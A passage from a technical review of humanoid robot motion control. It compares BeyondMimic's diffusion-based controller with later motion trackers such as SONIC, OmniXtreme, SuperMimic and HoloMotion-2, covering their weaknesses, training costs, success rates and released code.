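If the robot's own sensors had placed a pillar 20 cm too far to the left, the cost function would have steered the robot around the wrong spot, and the robot could have walked into the pillar even with a perfect diffusion model. These tasks also need motion capture, so they only work in the room where the cameras are installed, whereas the tracking policies have worked outdoors.

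Other humanoids already locate themselves without outside cameras. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, robots did this while running, using a laser sensor on the head and a three-dimensional map of the stadium that their teams had made beforehand. According to 新京报's *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the method was accurate to within centimetres. A year earlier, most autonomous runners followed the painted lane lines with a camera, and many strayed out of their lanes.

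With a similar map, the G1 could find its position and avoid walls and other fixed obstacles without motion capture. The map would not show a person who has just stepped into the robot's path. Obstacles still seem to be hard for running robots, since the rules of the games required robots to be fully autonomous after the start in most track events but not in the 400 m obstacle race.

### No tests with objects

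None of BeyondMimic's known tests involves handling an object. The robot copies badminton and tennis strokes without having to hit anything, and in the steered tasks, objects are only obstacles. The model predicts only the robot's body, so a cost function could not steer an object.

In humanoid robots generally, agility has advanced faster than dexterity. Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, reports that two robots at the Beijing games ran 100 m in less than Bolt's world record time of 9.58 seconds, but robots still had difficulty picking up beans with tweezers and opening jars. Eight of the 51 events tested such hand movements. In the events based on practical work, a robot generally received only half credit if a person controlled it remotely.

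Three of BeyondMimic's Stanford researchers, Truong, Tevet and Liu, have since used a different design for handling objects. HomeBody (Huh and colleagues), the system a G1 used to tidy a kitchen, has separate skills for walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. A general-purpose AI model uses images from the robot's camera to choose the next skill, and can choose again if a grasp fails. It also stores views of the room, so it can send the robot back for medicine that is no longer in sight.

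HomeBody joins skills much more loosely than BeyondMimic does. Its AI model plans what to do over minutes, whereas BeyondMimic's diffusion model generates the movement from one stride to the next. The two could be combined, with an AI model choosing waypoints and BeyondMimic carrying out the movement, but grasping would still require another skill.

### Why the model fails

Besides repetition, Liao and colleagues list four weaknesses of the November version.

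**Errors in the robot's estimate of its own state spread into the generated movement.** The diffusion model was trained on exact states from simulation, so it did not learn to allow for errors in its inputs. A wrong velocity estimate can make it predict a recovery step when the robot isn't falling, and taking that step can unbalance the robot. The cost function uses the same estimated state, so a 20 cm error in position also shifts the robot's stopping point by 20 cm.

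The August model had this problem even though motion capture improved its state estimates. Liao and colleagues report that it occasionally failed while recovering its balance, because unexpected contact between the ground and the robot's hands and feet made those estimates less reliable.

**The model predicts only 0.64 seconds ahead, which is too short for long plans.** At a walking speed of 1 m/s, the robot covers 64 cm in that time, or one or two steps. The model cannot predict that a corridor ends in a locked door, so its prediction doesn't change until the robot reaches the end.

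Even a single acrobatic movement can last longer than the diffusion model's prediction. The real robot's aerial cartwheel, performed by a tracking policy, turned at an average of 7.01 radians per second, or 257 degrees in 0.64 seconds. If the diffusion model performed the same movement, its prediction at the start of the turn would end before the landing. The robot could still land, because nearly all the model's training examples of the second half of a cartwheel end on the feet. But a cost function could not adjust the landing spot at take-off, when the robot has the most control over where it lands.

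A longer horizon would not automatically solve this, since Diffuse-CLoC did far worse among the pillars with two seconds than with one.

**The robot tends to stumble when a movement starts or ends.** Its starting pose rarely matches the first frame of the recording, and it may have few examples of how to move from one to the other. Full examples are also missing at the end, because each one needs 0.64 seconds of future movement and so can't begin in the last 0.64 seconds of a recording. This excludes less than half a percent of a three-minute dance but 13% of a five-second kick, including the moment when the robot has to steady itself. Adding a few seconds of standing still to both ends of every recording might help, although the robot would also have to learn to get into and out of the standing pose.

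**Guidance works better for coarse goals than for fine ones.** Many recorded movements fit a coarse goal such as turning left. A fine goal, such as placing the left foot 2 cm further forward, may fall between the recorded steps, and the network can easily smooth away such a small change.

This is another obstacle to handling objects, because an error of a few centimetres can make a grasp fail. Reinforcement learning can reward a policy for reducing that error, whereas BeyondMimic's diffusion model only learns to reproduce its examples.

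### Behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Liao and colleagues noticed in August that the diffusion model was "inert" in situations unlike its training data. When the robot had fallen, or when the frame that supports it during tests blocked its way, it tended to stay largely still, so an operator could lift it back into a normal position. In their experience, policies trained with reinforcement learning often make the robot move erratically in such situations, which endangers anyone trying to help.

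BeyondMimic does not explain the difference, but a possible explanation is that only the tracking policy has a recording to follow. The recording continues even when the robot is stuck, so the gap between the robot and its target grows, and the policy has learned to respond to such gaps with corrective commands. The diffusion model has no such target. If the last few states show a robot that is hardly moving, the most likely continuation may be to keep hardly moving. The stillness would then have the same cause as the model's tendency to repeat a pattern, which is helpful in another situation.

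The observation is weak evidence of a safety benefit. Liao and colleagues give two examples but don't report the number of trials or measure how fast or forcefully the joints moved. They also used a model that had learned only walking. The later model includes spin kicks and flip kicks, and a fallen robot's pose may resemble part of a roll or a jump up from the ground. The robot might then start that movement while someone is bending over it.

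In the same preprint, however, the joint-angle model failed "quickly and abruptly" after guidance had probably pushed it outside its training data, so a diffusion model does not always produce calm motion in unfamiliar situations. The joystick or waypoint cost still steers the prediction when the robot is stuck, so switching off guidance after a fall would be a sensible precaution.

Robots trained with reinforcement learning can also recover from disturbances without behaving erratically. In *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, Lindahl (2025) reports that robots controlled by BFM-Zero, which uses reinforcement learning, respond to a push by running a few steps, regaining their balance and standing still again. With the same policy, they can also box, dribble a ball and dance. A push is a milder test than being trapped against a frame, but the result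 suggests that how a policy is trained matters as much as whether it uses diffusion.

Stillness is also safe only in some positions, such as when the robot is lying on the floor or leaning against a frame. A robot that stops moving its legs mid-run will fall, and at 35 kg it can injure someone. If it has trapped a person's hand against a wall, it needs to move away. Researchers could test the claim by putting both kinds of policy in the same unfamiliar positions and measuring joint speed, contact force and the time until the robot is safe to touch.

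## Separate tracking policies or one tracker for all motions

BeyondMimic trains separate tracking policies and merges them afterwards. Most later trackers are single policies that learn a whole motion library from the start. The choice affects how well the robot moves, how much computation training takes, how the robot handles movements it has never practised, and how a user gives it a goal.

The introduction to *SuperMimic*, an October 2026 paper with the same first author as *BeyondMimic*, describes BeyondMimic's method as "distilling many clip-specific experts into one controller", so the team apparently still trained one policy per recording for the later versions. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) gives the total length of the 40 LAFAN1 recordings as 2.45 hours, which matches the 2.5 hours reported for those versions and suggests that the team trained about forty policies.

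A table in SuperMimic also lists DAgger (dataset aggregation) as the method for training BeyondMimic's latent code. In DAgger, the merged model controls the simulated robot, and an expert policy supplies the command it would have given in each situation. The training data therefore includes examples of how to recover from the merged model's own mistakes. In August 2025, the team could only approximate this by adding noise to the experts' commands.

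### Why one policy struggles with many motions

All the motions share one network, so an update that improves a backflip can make a slow dance worse. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated G1. They trained policies on larger and larger sets of extreme motions but always tested them on the same ten. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on those ten fell steadily as the sets grew, and beyond a certain number of training motions the robot failed much more often.

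SuperMimic trained a single policy on all 40 LAFAN1 recordings with PPO, using BeyondMimic's PPO settings. The target return, measured as a share of the maximum possible reward, was 0.82. After 18 hours the policy had reached 0.60 on one graphics chip (GPU), 0.70 on four and 0.72 on eight. BeyondMimic's choice to keep the recordings separate was therefore sensible, given its training method.

Hard passages also get less practice in a large collection. Chen found that a policy trained only on the most difficult LAFAN1 recording stops failing on it early in training. When a policy trained on the full collection, only about 1% of its practice went to the moments before that recording's hardest point.

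For ordinary movements, the problem is much smaller. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used PPO to train one policy on more than 11,000 motions, which took about 25 hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. The policy never fell in their simulated tests. These included walking, dancing, stretching and handling objects, but they do not mention flips or cartwheels. Training separate policies seems to help most with the acrobatics BeyondMimic is best known for.

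### Merging specialists into one tracker

OmniXtreme, from a Chinese team that includes Unitree staff, also starts by training one specialist policy per motion. Wang and colleagues combined LAFAN1 with about 60 extreme motions, such as flips, handsprings and breakdance moves, then used DAgger to merge the specialists into one policy.

The merged policy uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the program mixes an expert's command *a* with random noise *ε*:

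$$a_t = (1-t)\,a + t\,\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict *ε* − *a*, the direction from the command to the noise. At run time, the program starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches a command. Like BeyondMimic's diffusion model, this method can represent several good responses without averaging them.

However, OmniXtreme generates only the next command and needs a reference motion as input. It does not predict future states that a cost function could score, so it is still a tracker and cannot pursue a new goal the way BeyondMimic's diffusion model can.

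Wang and colleagues compared this approach with a single policy trained by reinforcement learning from the start, citing BeyondMimic for that method. They trained all the policies on the same motions, with networks of similar size.

| Success in simulation | All training motions | Extreme motions only | Unseen motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy from the start | 82.95% | 79.45% | 85.29% |
| Specialists merged into an ordinary network | 94.91% | 89.22% | 85.95% |
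| Specialists merged by flow matching | 97.17% | 95.16% | 89.23% |
| The same, after further training | 98.54% | 95.64% | 89.54% |

Using specialists accounted for most of the improvement on the training motions, since even an ordinary network gained 12 percentage points with them. On unseen motions, that network gained less than one point. Specialists evidently help a policy learn the motions it was trained on but do little by themselves for new ones.

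The further training adds a small second network that corrects the merged policy's commands. Wang and colleagues trained it in a more realistic simulation, in which motors lose torque at high speed, and varied the physical conditions more widely. They also penalized hard braking, because the motors have to absorb the power and a large enough surge can trigger the robot's electrical protection. For example, if a knee resists a landing with 60 N·m while bending at 10 radians per second, its motor has to absorb 600 watts.

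These changes made little difference in simulation but a large difference on the robot. Without them, flips and breakdancing were unreliable and the acrobatic moves always failed. Realistic motor limits were enough to stabilize the flips. Breakdancing also needed the wider variation, and the acrobatic moves needed both of these and the braking penalty. The final policy succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts on a real G1, including 53 of 55 flips and 12 of 15 acrobatic moves. This is a much better record of reliability than BeyondMimic's August preprint provides.

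### More motion and more computing

NVIDIA's tracker *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) relies on scale. The team trained one policy with PPO on 611 hours of motion, about 250 times as much as LAFAN1 contains. Training took seven days on 128 GPUs. They started from BeyondMimic's simulation settings. The two articles later appeared in the same issue of *Science Robotics*.

In tests of scale, increasing the amount of data, the size of the network and the number of GPUs each improved performance. On types of movement that were absent from training, the smallest network, with 1.2 million parameters, succeeded 98.0% of the time, while the largest, with 42 million, succeeded 99.6% of the time, failing a fifth as often.

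On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each. The average position error was 25.7 mm, compared with 22.3 mm in simulation. The feet were much less accurate, with an error of 53.7 mm on the robot and 29.0 mm in simulation.

### Learning through a model of the robot

SuperMimic also trains one policy on a large library but replaces PPO with a method that extracts more information from each simulated movement. PPO treats the simulator as a black box and uses only the reward each attempt earns. Because the commands for 29 joints vary at random, PPO needs many attempts to determine which command helped.

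SuperMimic trains a second network, called a world model, to predict the robot's next state from its current state and command. This network is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in any command would change the prediction. Suppose raising a knee command by 0.1 would lift the pelvis's predicted position by 1 cm a few steps later, which would add 0.03 to the reward. The gradient for that command is then 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3, and the program can use it to adjust the policy without a trial-and-error search.

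The policy practises in short predicted movements and learns to maximize

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c_t\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^H c_H V(s_H)$$

Here *r* is the predicted reward, *c* is the estimated probability that the robot has not yet failed, and *γ* is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The horizon *H* is 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. A critic, *V*, estimates the reward beyond that point, so the world model has to be accurate for only a fraction of a second. When SuperMimic was tested in simulation without the critic, the robot kept stumbling after even a gentle push.

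Meanwhile, the policy controls robots in an ordinary simulator, and the program uses the results to keep correcting the world model. The idea comes from animation, where *SuperTrack* used a learned model to train simulated characters. The method suits large motion libraries because the same physics applies to the robot's body in every motion. As the library grew from 1 hour to 264 hours, the world model's prediction error stayed about the same.

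On LAFAN1, SuperMimic reached the 0.82 target in 1.2 hours on one GPU, whereas PPO had not reached it after 18 hours on eight. Both policies used the same motions, reward and network sizes, so this comparison is the best evidence that the training method caused the improvement.

After three hours of training on one H100 GPU, SuperMimic earned a higher return than SONIC's released policy. The SuperMimic paper then counted failures on 129,514 motions.

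| Motion group | Motions | SONIC's failures | SuperMimic, 3 hours on 1 GPU | SuperMimic, 9.8 hours on 2 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 44 | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| Side rolls | 22 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Broad jumps | 24 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Lying down, resting and getting up | 99 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| All others | 129,325 | 70 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 129,514 | 179 | 25 | 0 |

Both trackers succeed on more than 99.8% of the motions, so they differ almost entirely on rare, difficult movements. Both were trained on the benchmark motions, so zero failures shows that SuperMimic learned its whole library, not that it can follow any new movement.

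The failure rule is also lenient. A run fails only if the pelvis is more than 25 cm too high or too low, or if its tilt is far off (by about 78 degrees when the recorded pelvis is upright). The robot can drift across the room or misplace a hand without failing. SuperMimic used this rule in training, while SONIC judges success by the heights of the pelvis, hands and feet.

The claimed saving of about 7,200-fold in GPU-hours also needs some adjustment, because SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much motion and its L40 GPUs have as little as 1/5.5 of the H100's peak speed, depending on the type of calculation. Adjusting fully for both differences still leaves a saving of more than 500-fold. The saving may be smaller, though, because SONIC's seven days cover its entire training run, and it may have come close to its final return earlier.

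SuperMimic has less evidence from hardware. It shows a real G1 performing a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips with a single policy, but does not report a success rate.

Training has become even faster since October. Chen, working only in simulation, reached the 0.82 target on all 40 LAFAN1 recordings in an average of 3.4 minutes on one RTX 4090, with no failed recordings in three successive tests. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) cuts training time for motion tracking and for walking on rough terrain to under one minute by having several learners update the policy in parallel.

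| Single tracker | Training motion | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | 611 hours | 128 L40 GPUs | 7 days |
| Amadio and Mingo Hoffman | 11,151 clips | 1 RTX 4090 | 25 hours |
| SuperMimic | 265 hours | 1 H100 | 3 hours |
| BlinkMimic | 2.45 hours | 1 RTX 4090 | 3.4 minutes |

These trackers were trained to different standards, so the times are only a rough guide. But BlinkMimic took minutes to learn the same recordings for which BeyondMimic probably trained about forty policies. The amount of computing required is no longer a good reason to prefer either approach. Specialists could still be worth training if they copied each movement more accurately. Someone could test this by training a specialist on each LAFAN1 recording and comparing its tracking error with that of a SuperMimic policy.

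### Movements the robot has never practised

A specialist policy is trained on a single recording, so it is unlikely to track a new one. To compare BeyondMimic with SONIC on new motions, Luo and colleagues used BeyondMimic's public code to train one policy on all of LAFAN1.

| Test motions | BeyondMimic, retrained | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| New types of movement (7,016 clips) | 82.0% | 98.5% |
| New performances of types in SONIC's training (9,395 clips) | 85.4% | 99.2% |
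| PHUMA, a collection taken largely from video (68,326 clips) | 73.8% | 97.2% |

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the policies had different training data, so the table mostly shows the value of training on 250 times as much motion. Given that, 82% is a respectable result for a method designed to learn one recording at a time. Neither this test nor OmniXtreme's uses BeyondMimic's separate policies or its diffusion model, so "BeyondMimic" in such tables refers only to its tracking method.

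The new trackers look less general in *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on HumanTracker, a benchmark of 2,500 motions that are mostly absent from the competing systems' training data. SONIC succeeded on 93.7% of everyday movements and 83.6% of highly dynamic ones, but only 19.5% of movements on the ground. HoloMotion-2 reached 93.2%, 88.4% and 28.7%. Every tracker in the test still had difficulty with getting up, crawling and rolling.

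More data may not solve this. Liu and colleagues trained versions of HoloMotion-2 on 300 to nearly 3,000 hours of motion. The average success rate across categories was about 73–74% with the smaller sets and 74.7% with the full set. SONIC improved with more data, but its smallest set was only about 22 hours, so most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred hours.

### A generative model that also practises

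HoloMotion-2 is the closest of these systems to BeyondMimic's second stage. It generates future states and commands together, which it learned to do from an expert tracker using DAgger. Liu and colleagues then trained the whole model further by reinforcement learning through a world model, as in SuperMimic. The whole process took about five days on eight GPUs.

The extra training raised the average success rate on HumanTracker from 48.9% to 76.8%, slightly above the teacher's 75.1%. It also cut joint-angle error by almost three-quarters.

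This weakens one of Omar and colleagues' arguments for a separate tracker, since HoloMotion-2 shows that a state-action model can also be trained to recover from its own mistakes. The result also suggests that BeyondMimic's diffusion model, which had no such training, could improve considerably with the same design. Liu and colleagues compare HoloMotion-2 with SONIC and several other trackers, but not with BeyondMimic, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

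### How the user sets a goal

A general tracker still needs a reference motion, and SONIC gets one from a planner. The user chooses a speed, direction and style, and the planner generates 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement toward a suitable pose. It can replan every tenth of a second.

Luo and colleagues train SONIC's planner and tracker on the same motions and add errors to the tracker's references during training. This reduces the mismatch between planner and tracker that BeyondMimic was designed to avoid. In a simulated test at speeds of up to 5 m/s, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs, compared with 86 for OpenHomie, a controller built specifically for walking.

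SONIC also converts each reference into a short code, called a token, and another AI model can produce these tokens from camera images and instructions. Controlled this way, a real G1 put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 attempts. It also picked up a drinks can, opened a bin with its foot and threw the can away in 6 of 10 attempts. BeyondMimic has no comparable results with objects.

SuperMimic trains an extra network for each kind of command. For speed and turning commands, the median error was 16% when this network learned from a reward for following the command and 49% when it learned by imitating recordings. HoloMotion-2 accepts target positions for a few body parts at chosen times and fills in the rest of the movement.

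These methods work well for the commands their designers planned for. To add table tennis, Liu and colleagues had to give HoloMotion-2 a new input for the point where the racket should meet the ball. BeyondMimic needs only a new cost function for each new movement goal. This flexibility is now the strongest argument for its design, although its developers have measured it much less thoroughly than the later teams have measured tracking.

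### Design choices that lasted

SuperMimic keeps BeyondMimic's reward almost unchanged. It uses the same four copying scores but drops the penalty for pressing body parts together. With PPO, a policy could earn extra reward by pressing two limbs against each other, because the contact damped the random variation in its commands. SuperMimic's practice runs have no such variation, so pressing limbs together earns no extra reward.

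SuperMimic also keeps the soft joints and varies the same three physical properties by small amounts, but it omits the random pushes. Its policy still works on the real robot, which supports BeyondMimic's limited randomization. However, OmniXtreme's breakdancing results suggest that fast movements with many changes of contact need more randomization.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also tested BeyondMimic's choice to give the policy the recorded joint speeds as well as the angles. Without the speeds, every type of tracking error grew by 7% to 15%. In another test, they trained a teacher with extra information from the simulator, using that teacher to guide the final policy. This reduced some errors by up to 8% but increased another by the same amount, so the extra stage is hardly worthwhile for ordinary motions.

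The inputs have changed more. BeyondMimic's policy receives information about only the current moment, while SONIC and SuperMimic receive several future frames and the last ten sensor readings. Ten readings seem to be enough, since Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found no clear benefit from using 20.

BeyondMimic gives its policy estimates of the robot's position and linear velocity, except for some movements with a lot of ground contact. SONIC and SuperMimic leave out both estimates for all movements.

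Adaptive sampling is still common, but Chen questions the usual way of choosing what to practise. During training, when the commands are noisy and the physics varies, a policy does not always fail in the same places as the finished policy. BlinkMimic therefore tests the averaged policy separately and directs some practice to the places where it fails. The evidence for this change is weak. Training without the change reached the target slightly sooner, but the resulting policies failed 18 times in later tests, compared with 9 for policies trained with it.

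### The released code and its reuse

The Berkeley group has two public BeyondMimic code repositories on GitHub, under the account HybridRobotics. One is for training tracking policies, and the other is for running them in a second simulator or on a robot. According to the group's description, the training repository covers motion tracking, so other researchers cannot use it to train the diffusion model.

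The tracking code is widely used. NVIDIA credits it for parts of SONIC's software, and Luo and colleagues could retrain BeyondMimic for their comparison because the code was public. The method is also part of mjlab, a training program by Zakka and colleagues. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman built their own open-source tracker on mjlab.

Wang and Shi (2026), in *RedirectMimic*, used BeyondMimic's tracking method in mjlab to train a G1 to leave out certain arm movements even when the reference motion contains them. During further training, the policy still receives the original motion, but the reward compares the robot's movement with an edited version in which the arm stays low. In simulation, the robot raised its arm overhead in 2.7% of the test runs, down from 73.7%, and fell only slightly more often.

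The diffusion model's code is not public, so researchers have to rebuild the model before they can test it, as Omar and colleagues did with the August version. This may be one reason later papers compare their systems with BeyondMimic's tracking far more often than with its ability to follow new goals.
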